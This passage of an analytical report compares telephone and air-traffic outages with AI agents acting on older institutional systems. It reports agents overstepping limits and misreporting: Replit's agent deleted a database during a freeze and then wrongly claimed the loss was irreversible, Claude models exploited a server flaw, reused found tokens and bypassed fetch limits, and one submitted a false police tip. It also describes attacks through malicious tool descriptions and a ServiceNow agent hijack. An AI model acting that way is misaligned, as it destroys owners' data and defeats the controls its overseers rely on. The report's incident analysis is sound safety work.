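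*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA put the flood at roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Most modern equipment could easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but the older parts of the network could not. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications signals were intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. At times both the main and the backup lines failed. The government halted departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the connections from El Dorado and from radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas.

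No AI agent was involved. The technician was an Air Force veteran who had done the same job many times, and the explanations from the FAA, L3Harris and the router's maker all concern routers, wiring and configuration. JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the National Security Agency also had outages that month, but officials described the failures as separate.

The organizations involved explain the flood differently. On 30 November L3Harris attributed it to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by switching one circuit from copper to fibre. The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee that the cause was a faulty fibre line in El Dorado combined with a forced router installation, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper,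 maintained that the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

These accounts could all be partly true, because a bad line or an unusual setting may have exposed an existing mismatch. But each company has a reason to prefer its own version. L3Harris's explanation makes the router's maker responsible for the lasting repair, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise's places the responsibility on L3Harris. The FAA's written account, dated 15 November, still described the root cause as under investigation when L3Harris published its statement.

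Officials defended the installation by pointing out that technicians had put in the same device at least 68 times before without problems. This was good evidence that the router usually worked with the older network, but weaker evidence about how it would work with an unusual combination of circuit, settings and neighbouring equipment.

After the outage, the FAA switched off the function responsible for the flood on more than 60 other Juniper routers. It also stopped installing new ones, as ABC News reported in *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026). L3Harris took temporary measures and asked the manufacturer to change the router's software, but the manufacturer had not done so by the end of November.

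News reports give different numbers of disrupted flights because they count different things. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reported more than 10,000 flights delayed on the Friday itself. The FAA later counted about 12,462 cancellations, though it cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Airlines kept cancelling flights for days while they repositioned aircraft and crews, so the FAA's count probably covers more than one day. Adding the two figures could count some flights twice, since an airline can delay a flight and then cancel it.

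### Which of these were feature interactions?

The strict definition requires each feature to work as intended on its own. So if engineers could have found the error by checking one component against its own specification, the failure started as an ordinary fault, however far it later spread.

AT&T's outage started as an ordinary fault. The signalling processor was supposed to handle two call attempts in quick succession, and it could not. AT&T fixed the problem by correcting its own code, and the New York switch's recovery routine had worked as designed. There is also a case for calling the outage a feature interaction. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the flaw appeared to lie in a new feature that AT&T had added as a backup, and the flaw did harm only when another switch went through its recovery routine. Kuhn also attributes the outage to interactions between systems that were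 trying to agree about a failed switch. Interaction explains how a fault in one program stopped half the calls on a national network, but not why the program was wrong.

The case is clearer for 1991. The patch had a 6 in place of a D, so it did not do what its author intended, regardless of the surrounding equipment. The flood of messages, the units that acted on false information and the callers who redialled all made the outages larger. Perpiglia warned the subcommittee that investigators might find other causes, because the networks linked equipment from many manufacturers, but the FCC's investigators put most of the blame on the software.

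On L3Harris's account, the ground stop is the closest of the three to a true feature interaction. The new router had worked at other sites, and the old equipment had carried air traffic data for years. They failed when they were combined in one particular installation. Researchers also call cases like this cross-system interaction failures, in which separately built systems each meet their own specifications but are built on mismatched assumptions about each other.

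If the installer set the router up wrongly, however, the ground stop began as a single fault, like an earlier FAA outage. Hanson recounts an inspector general's finding that in 2009 a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. A defective fibre line would also count as a single fault, at least as the trigger. To settle the question, engineers would need to know what each router was supposed to do when a connection failed, and whether it did.

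Different tests would have been needed to catch these failures. DSC could have caught its error by testing one small patch for four months, as it did with other software. AT&T had tested its update thoroughly and would have needed a more specific test, with two call attempts a hundredth of a second apart while a switch was updating its map. If L3Harris is right about the routers, engineers would have had to connect the new device to the older model, over the kind of circuit the technician used in El Dorado, and watch what the two sent each other, because testing the new device alone would not have been enough.

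## What changes when the added feature is an AI agent?

If an old router and a new one clash under certain settings, they will very probably clash whenever those settings are used, because both follow fixed programs. An AI agent on the same network would follow a plan that its model works out during the task, and the plan might be different next time. Agents also work faster than the staff they assist, often while logged in as them. A supplier can also change the model without changing the software around it.

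### Behaviour chosen at run time

Suppose a housing office tells its agent to pass any letter that mentions a disability to a caseworker. The agent does so in testing, but some weeks later it answers a nearly identical letter from a tenant without involving anyone, even though nobody has changed anything. This can happen because a model usually produces its text partly by chance, and one different early step can lead to a different plan.

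Current models' results still vary a good deal when they repeat the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports five runs per model on the same programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, but in all five runs on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but passed only 12 of them every time.

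Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a score. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

On a measure of consistency, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. In tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

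The strict definition of a feature interaction depends on whether the base system plus one feature satisfies a requirement. An agent may satisfy the requirement in some runs and not in others, so the result is a rate. If the housing agent follows its rule in 99% of runs, a test of ten letters will probably show no failures, but an office that handles 500 such letters a week should expect about five failures a week.

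The requirement may also be vague. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, gives "escalate appropriately" as a typical goal for an agent. A tester has to decide what was appropriate before marking the result right or wrong.

### Combinations nobody designed

An agent with ten tools can make four calls in 10,000 different sequences, and the number grows with each further call. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who asks which team members have overspent their travel budget. The model has three tools, which list the team, fetch one person's expenses and look up a budget limit. It writes a short program that fetches the expenses of all 20 people at once, adds up each person's expenses and compares each total with the limit. The developers of the three tools did not write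 that program, and the model will write another for the next request.

*CAGE-1* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents in companies, describes a personnel agent that retrieves an outdated leave policy and also remembers an exception that somebody once allowed. Each may be an accurate record of its time, but together they can lead to a decision that no current rule supports.

### Pace and borrowed logins

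Old systems often depend on an unwritten limit, which is how fast people can type. In a hypothetical benefits office, the system prints a letter for every change of address overnight, before it calculates the next day's payments. Caseworkers make about 200 changes a day. An agent told to fix badly formatted postcodes makes 40,000 in an afternoon. The printing lasts until noon, so the payments go out late, although the agent and the printing program both did what their designers intended.

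The model used to limit how fast an agent could act, because each step required another run of the model, which took from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. A program like the one for the travel budgets removes most of these pauses. Anthropic estimates that such a program avoids at least 19 runs when a task needs 20 calls.

An agent's speed matters most when a system is already failing. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents repair failing systems without asking first. Many repairs will work, but Hochstein fears a complex outage in which the agents make matters worse before any engineer steps in. The engineers would then have to untangle both the original fault and the agents' changes. This is a forecast, though it fits Kuhn's finding that most software failures in telephone networks happened during recovery from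 another problem.

Agents also often act with a person's permissions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) explains that some MCP servers log in with credentials that the user enters in their settings. The application normally asks the user to confirm each call, but an "auto-run" mode turns off these confirmations.

When an agent acts through an employee's login, the old system records only the employee. Many accounting systems require one person to enter a large payment and a second person to approve it. If both employees have connected the same agent to their accounts, it can enter the payment under one login and approve it under the other. The ledger then shows two names, but no second person has looked at the payment.

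### Text that can act as an instruction

The # button caused trouble because two services treated the same tone as a command. With an agent, any text might be a command, because the application combines the user's request, the tool descriptions and the retrieved records into one stream, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions.

Old records contain many notes that staff wrote for one another. A patient's file might include the line "if no reply by Friday, cancel remaining appointments". A receptionist would recognise that this refers to a course of physiotherapy that ended years ago, but an agent that opens the file to confirm next week's appointments might follow the note and cancel them.

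Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, Xu (2026) warns that untrusted content can manipulate an agent's use of tools. The list of tools can also carry an attack. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested language models used only to choose tools for an agent, and found that a malicious tool description could fully control the choice.

### Updates from outside

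An institution that rents a model may not know when the model has changed or be able to go back to the old version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers can change a model, its safety rules or the machines it runs on without changing the address that other software calls. AT&T knew when it had loaded new software into its switches, and it could go back to the old version after the outage.

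Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven versions of Claude and repeated each prompt three to five times. Some versions formatted errors differently from others, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. A person would hardly notice that layer, but an old payroll program built to read plain rows might reject the whole file. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspect a silent update, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the change.

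Model updates usually help on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) shows that average accuracy can rise while individual cases that used to work now fail, and that no single measure predicts which ones. The losses can be small. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tests models on judging search results, found a regression rate of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with one of its prompts. But a provider's release happens outside the institution's own change process, so that process doesn't trigger a new round of tests. *Recursive Governance* (2026) therefore proposes suspending an agent after each new model version until it passes its tests again.

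### Tool-space interference

New tools can also make the agent itself perform worse. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (September 2025) defines tool-space interference as cases where reasonable tools or agents reduce overall effectiveness when present together. The agent may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail.

In Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, a coordinating agent assigns work to others that browse the web, write code, run commands and read files. If developers add an agent with tools for GitHub, a site that stores software projects, the coordinator can do the same job through the website, the command line or the new tools. But if one agent switches to a different version of the project in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. Permission to use the new tools also doesn't log the browser in. Each agent might finish the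 job alone, but together they can end up working on different versions.

Microsoft Research examined 1,470 MCP servers that started properly, drawn from two public registries, to find out how common the conditions for such trouble are. A program listed their tools, and the language model GPT-4.1 planned test calls. The survey measured responses in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

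| Measure | Typical | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on one server | 4 or fewer | 256 |
| Length of a tool's response, in tokens | 98 | 557,766 |
| Levels of nesting in a tool's inputs | 2 | 20 |

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Sixteen tools each returned more than 128,000 tokens in a single call, enough to overflow GPT-4o's window. Failed calls can also use up space. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes loops in which each failure adds the whole history to the model's input again.

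The survey also found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 responses that servers marked as normal contained errors. These unmarked errors seem to resemble the missing busy signal that kept automatic callback from starting. An agent that relies on the server to mark errors will carry on as if the call had worked.

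These figures describe conditions that might cause interference. Microsoft Research did not measure how much adding a particular server worsened agents' performance. The survey could not fully test servers that require a login, which include many of the most popular ones. Like Stein's study, it covered only public servers.

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, measured the effect directly, using a working office assistant's catalogue and requests that did not name the tool they needed. Their score, F1, combines the share of chosen tools that were suitable with the share of suitable tools that were chosen. GPT-5.4's score fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with 584. Even when the model was given a list of 20 tools that included every suitable one, its score fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the catalogue grew. Part of this drop came from the scoring, because a larger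 catalogue has more suitable tools to find. But the share of chosen tools that were suitable also fell in the main test, from 68% to 60%, which indicates that the model became worse at telling tools apart.

Larger catalogues can also lead a model to call tools too often or not often enough. In *OverAct* (2026), excess tool calls increased as the pool grew from 4 to 24 tools and then levelled off. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the share of requests in which a model called no tools rose from 8% to 19% when more tools were available.

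Microsoft Research addressed its recommendations to four groups:

- The people who maintain MCP should add formal namespaces, so that two tools called "search" remain distinct, and a way to pass local files to remote servers.
- Server developers should publish the expected length and delay of responses, and the models they tested with.
- Developers of the applications that connect to servers should resolve name clashes themselves and shorten or split long responses.
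- Marketplaces should look for compatibility problems and could offer tool descriptions suited to each model.

Easterbrook and Payne, in *Tool-space Interference*, a later talk on the same work, add that marketplaces could reject servers with too many tools.

Some remedies already work. When Anthropic let its models search for tools instead of loading every description at the start, accuracy in its own tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did better without the search and gained less from it, which fits Microsoft's expectation that the problem will ease with each generation. According to its documentation, Anthropic now turns tool search on by default, but it still warns that accuracy declines with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. The problem has not disappeared in newer models. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 found 90%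 of the relevant tools, but only about 20% of the tools it selected were relevant.

Adding more tools is often still worthwhile. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that tools generally improved performance on computer tasks, but helped less when a task required combining several.

### How far the telephone comparison holds

The causes seen in telephone systems reappear with little change. Server developers work separately and cannot know what else a user will install. If two servers both name a tool "search", they clash as telephone features did over the # button. The context window is a shared resource, like the single bridge that call waiting and three-way calling both needed. *EAIR* (2026) sets up a similar contest between company agents, which decide on compensation payments separately but must together stay under a shared cap. Matching these cases to the telephone causes is an inference, but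 *Feature Interactions on Steroids* had already made the general connection for machine-learned components.

Rai measured how agents perform when one assumption, the format of a tool's output, is left undocumented. Three models wrote programs to call tools in a simulated company, with and without notes on what each tool returns. Without the notes, Nemotron's success rate fell from 55.5% to 16.0% and Gemma's from 89.1% to 66.4%. Qwen, the best of the three, fell only from 99.2% to 97.5%. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that a capable agent can work out an undocumented format that makes a weaker one fail.

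The main difference from telephony is that engineers cannot list every state an agent can be in, because its state includes all the text in the model's context. Au and Atlee could search for conflicts because their models listed every state of a feature and every transition between states. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies a related problem when several agents work together. Testers can infer how the whole system will behave from its parts only if someone has specified how the parts interact, but agents interact through text that one writes during the task and another interprets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system over many rounds, since agents that are safe alone may not be safe together.

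Improving one component can even make the whole system's output worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* describes an experiment on a photo-captioning system in which one model lists the objects, a second writes possible sentences and a third picks the best. For a picture of a teddy bear, the first model wrongly listed a computer. When researchers corrected the list by hand, the final caption now included a person holding the bear, though there was no person in the picture. If each component had an exact specification, correcting one might expose a fault in another, but it should not make the whole system less correct.

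This difference is easy to overstate because most ordinary software has only informal specifications, if any. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that they compare agents with a simplified picture of traditional testing. An agent also acts only through its tools, and Xu describes designs in which software checks each proposed call against fixed rules before running it. Telephone methods should therefore still be useful where the agent calls its tools, though this too is an inference.

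Divided ownership predates AI agents. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* notes that by the early 1990s telephone networks already connected different providers and equipment from many manufacturers. A telephone company still ran its own switches, whereas an agent's model, its MCP server and the old system may belong to three organizations. The larger change is that a model's owner can alter its behaviour for every customer at once, without any of them installing anything.

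### Agents that learn the quirks

An agent may also protect people from the faults of an old system. Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* (2026) describes how staff keep such systems working by knowing which details to enter twice and which warnings to ignore. Amazon trains agents to do the same by having them practise, through trial and error, on imitations of state-agency, airline and benefits websites that its researchers build with the delays and faults deliberately included.

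In one exercise, a state agency's page submits a form, pauses and resets without explanation. The agent has to check what the system recorded, re-enter only what is missing and try again without corrupting anything. In another, the agent adds a pet to a flight booking on a site that may silently drop the request. An agent that handles such behaviour well could give users one stable interface to several old systems, and the institution could gradually replace the parts behind it. The agent could also keep programmers' knowledge in use after they retire.

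The evidence for this is thin. Amazon Science describes the exercises but gives only one specific result, in which an agent filling in a simulated benefits application noticed that it had added only one dependent and corrected the omission without starting again. The article gives no success rates, no comparison with staff or an untrained agent, and no results from a real agency. Other research supports part of the case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that agents now solve more tasks than human baselines on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, but may fail when they repeat a task they have already completed.

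Amazon also trains the model as one system with the controls on its tools and the logic that coordinates them. Easterbrook and Payne call this vertical integration and attribute interference to users adding tools that the original team never tested. The two companies' accounts are therefore compatible. An agent could handle a benefits website well but perform worse once the agency connects it to three more systems.

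A harder problem is that some quirks are safeguards. Amazon's exercises include warnings that the agent must dismiss before it can continue, so practice on an imitation website can teach it that dismissing a warning lets it finish. An asterisk after a supplier's name may mean "do not pay yet", but the software still allows the payment, so the agent won't learn the rule from practice unless somebody who knows it builds it into the exercise. Training would also store what the agent learned in the model's internal settings, where staff cannot look it up. A later version might lose some of it, so the agency would have to repeat the exercises after every update to check.

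## What has gone wrong when AI agents acted on existing systems?

On live systems, AI agents have deleted customers' records, summarised emails that companies had marked confidential and sent the police an invented tip about a murder. Six cases between July 2025 and October 2026 have enough first-hand evidence to reconstruct, though one happened only in a security researcher's demonstration. In each, an agent or AI assistant itself took the harmful action or exposed the data, unlike in outages that began in AI-written code. Few are feature interactions in the strict sense. More often, somebody had given the agent too much access, or the model or some ordinary code was wrong.

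### Three deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's instructions. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing more without permission, which he called a "code and action freeze". On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the database. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

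When Lemkin asked, the agent reported that it had run commands without authorisation. It also reported, wrongly, that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes along with code, and Replit recovered the data. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, because the model generates it afterwards from the text in its context.

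Lemkin had relied on the freeze to block changes, but it was only a message in a conversation, and the agent kept the same access to the live database as before. He complained afterwards that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and talk, along with automatic separation of live and development databases. The case is weak evidence about legacy systems because, according to an article reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built the whole app inside Replit with the agent's help.

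PocketOS is closer to the kind of software that institutions depend on. Car rental companies use it for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and some have subscribed for five years. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Together with TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane's account gives this sequence:

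1. The agent hit a problem in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes.
2. It had access to a token, a kind of stored password, for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The token's permissions reached beyond staging to the live system.
3. It sent Railway one request to delete a volume, the unit of storage that held the live database. Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
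4. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same request deleted them.

An AI agent from Cursor deleted PocketOS's entire database in about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS started to rebuild what it could by hand. The data was back by 30 April, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

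Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and said Railway had been encouraging its customers to use coding agents. His company chose the agent and held the token, so he has a reason to emphasize other people's mistakes. But the weaknesses he lists are specific, and they explain the size of the loss better than the model's error does. If the token had been limited to staging, the same mistake would have destroyed only a test copy. Even after the live database was deleted, PocketOS could have restored it that afternoon from backups stored elsewhere.

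The third deletion happened inside Amazon, and the parties still disagree about it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in February 2026. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

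The Financial Times reported that Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" for an incident in December. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. According to the article, the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon had also told the newspaper that AI's involvement was "a coincidence" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

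Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the same environment by hand. But to judge whether an engineer would have done so, an outsider would need to know what the engineers asked Kiro to do and why it chose deletion, and Amazon's rebuttal covers neither. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which closes the gap the employees described and supports that part of their account.

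Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about the number of incidents. The newspaper reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that this event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its rebuttal that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon did not describe the event.

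### A new agent behind an old chatbot

ServiceNow's software handles internal requests at large organizations, such as password resets and laptop orders. For years it has included a chatbot called Virtual Agent, which identifies an employee's request and then follows a fixed script. It can do only what a developer wrote into that script. Employees can also reach the chatbot from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. For each outside message, it must identify both the program that sent the message and the employee who wrote it.

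ServiceNow later added AI agents and let them use the same route. Aaron Costello's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* (AppOmni, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the new connections. Every customer's copy accepted the same built-in credential from the sending program. The connections also matched a person to an account by email address, without a second check such as a code on a phone. An outsider who had the credential could therefore pass as any employee whose address they knew.

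Costello judged the risk from these two weaknesses alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could send a misleading message to the support staff but would not see their replies. AI agents increased the risk, because the chatbot contained an internal script for starting them and ServiceNow had supplied all its customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider used that agent to obtain an administrator's account.

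Any active agent could run through the chatbot if the apparent user had the right permissions, though customers generally believed that an agent could run only where they had deployed it. Switching on an agent for one team therefore also exposed it through the chatbot, an older entry point.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it within a week and removed the example agent. The companies published the details in January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni, which sells security for such software, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. That ranking is hard to check, but the technical account is well supported. ServiceNow's own entry in the public vulnerability register, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists both the agent product and the older chatbot interface as affected.

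### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers a worker's questions by searching that worker's emails and documents. Many companies label sensitive emails as confidential, and an administrator can set a rule to exclude labelled items from Copilot's answers. In early 2026, Copilot Chat applied this rule to the inbox but not to the Sent Items or Drafts folders, and summarised labelled emails from those two folders.

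Accounts differ on when the bug began. The radio station WFMD dates it to 21 January. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* gives that as the day customers first reported it, which would mean it began earlier. The administrator who wrote that article had not noticed anything wrong, although their organization was among those affected.

The same article shows how the rule should work. Its author sent a message about an imaginary "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. An administrator who ran this test only on inbox messages would have seen it succeed for as long as the fault lasted.

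The Office bug that exposed confidential emails to Copilot probably did little damage. Microsoft's statement describes the emails as ones the user had written, so most people would have seen summaries of their own words. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that long threads may also have included other people's messages. Microsoft maintained that nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. But a company may also label a text to keep it away from automated processing altogether, and the rule failed to do that. Microsoft corrected the code.

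Copilot Chat barely acted as an agent in this case, since it read emails without changing anything. The case still belongs with the others because a new AI feature read records that an older control was supposed to protect.

### A false tip and other visits to real websites

On the night of 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders received a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written during an automated test at Anthropic. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned somebody "matching the description" near the scene, but the site had published no description.

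Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), acknowledges that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

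The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had found it only on 28 September, 72 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October.

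Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content", without trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible given the task, though Anthropic added that its view might change. Claude's intent makes little difference to the police, who cannot tell from a form that its contents are an example. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

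The report covers several other cases. In most of them, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence":

- Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a flaw in a program on the university's server and used it to run its own commands there.
- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map, and used them to query the server behind the map directly.
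- The same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard during a statistics project and used it to obtain data for which the agency charges a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching webpages.

Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moved some of them offline, and changed its training. It also built a tool that blocked all the described cases in its own tests. This is a modest result because Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next agent may find a different form or token.

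### Interaction, excess permission or plain error?

Investigators of these cases did not use Cameron's three causes, so the placements below are inferences.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Cameron's cause | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Telling the agent to stop changes will stop them | Limit of support: the only signal for a freeze was a chat message | Model error and excess permission |
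| PocketOS | Whoever asks to delete a volume has decided to | Violated assumption | Model error and excess permission, with an older interaction |
| Kiro | An engineer's role allows only what the work needs | Violated assumption | Excess permission; the agent's part is in dispute |
| ServiceNow | An email address shows who is speaking | Violated assumption | Security fault that the agents made far worse |
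| Copilot | The confidentiality rule covers every folder | Violated assumption | Ordinary coding fault |
| Police tip | Whoever fills in the form is a person with something to report | Violated assumption | Probably an interaction |
| Property map and dashboard | Visitors use only what the page displays | Violated assumption | Model error and weak access control |

Nearly every case in the table involves a violated assumption, so Cameron's narrower causes are more useful for telling the cases apart. ServiceNow had a naming problem because it used an address to identify a person. The property map gave visitors access to more data than its designers intended. The police tip crossed a boundary between organizations, because Anthropic's engineers wrote one list of forbidden actions for websites they had never seen.

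The police tip comes nearest to the strict definition. Anthropic's test was supposed to produce example tasks without logging in, buying anything or doing damage, which would be harmless on most webpages. The police form was supposed to gather information from people who have some, and presumably does when its visitors are human. When Anthropic connected the two, the form received a statement from a nonexistent witness. However, a person with the same instructions would probably have stopped before sending the police a false statement about a murder. Anthropic seems to agree, because it lists the case among forms that Claude should not have submitted. The model's judgement therefore failed as well, but that failure became possible because nobody had written down a rule that people usually follow without being told.

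The PocketOS incident also contains a clearer interaction, between two Railway features, that doesn't involve the agent. Railway's backups could restore a database after a mistake inside it, and its delete request removed a volume when a customer asked. Both worked as designed, but the backups were on the volume, so deleting it left the customer with nothing to restore. A tired engineer could have caused the same loss by sending the delete request, which in this case the agent sent within seconds.

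Excess permission and interaction are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Engineers may hold an overly broad role for years without causing harm because they know not to delete a live environment, just as the purchasing clerks know what the asterisk means. That protection disappears when an agent is given the role. Amazon's "user error" and the employees' complaint about AI tools could both describe this situation. Whether it occurred with Kiro depends on how long the engineer had held the permissions, which Amazon has not published.

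ServiceNow's shared credential was a defect under any interpretation, so the case fails the strict test. But the test can be too strict for someone deciding what to repair first. For example, Costello would have rated this defect as minor in a system that had only the scripted chatbot.

No case in the table involves a timing failure, such as two agents spending the same budget at once. These failures may be rare so far because few institutions run several agents on one system. They are also hard to notice and even harder to reproduce, so their absence from a list of publicised failures is weak evidence that they don't occur.

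### Counting failures without counting successes

These cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many agents did similar work without incident. They are also not enough to tell whether agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for mistakes made with or without them.

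The way each case became public also shaped the sample. Lemkin and Crane described their own cases on social media, and Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper. AppOmni's business benefits from finding flaws. Anthropic published its own cases, but companies don't always disclose theirs. According to a report that Bot Mutiny cites, Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

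Deletions are probably over-represented among reported failures. A business notices within minutes that its reservations have vanished, but the company that ran the test didn't notice the false tip for ten weeks. If an agent entered the wrong bank account for a supplier, the record might look normal, and the first complaint would come when the supplier's payment didn't arrive. Staff might then assume that someone had mistyped the account number.

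None of the cases involves a bank's ledger, a hospital's records or an air traffic system. ServiceNow's chatbot comes closest to an agent added to an old institutional system, and the harm there occurred only in a demonstration. Institutions may have kept agents away from their oldest software, kept quiet about the results, or had few problems. The published cases are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

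Incident databases don't show how often agents fail. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, groups newspaper stories about Kiro and Amazon's rebuttal under a single incident. This is a sensible way to record a dispute, but it means the number of reports reflects press interest rather than the number of failures. Surveys by security vendors call for even more caution, because a company that sells controls for agents has an interest in a high figure for "rogue agents", and respondents may apply the phrase to anything from a deleted database to a badly worded email. A useful survey would have to define the event and ask how many agents each respondent ran, and for how long.

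*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) is unusual in reporting how many records were searched. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. In all four, Claude was told during an outside partner's evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

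The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts does not measure the risk of connecting an agent to a payroll system. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no outside system to damage. The search also looked for break-ins of a certain severity, which would exclude a false tip typed into a public form. An earlier automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set that was later found to have internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident.

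## What happens when AI speeds up changes to old systems?

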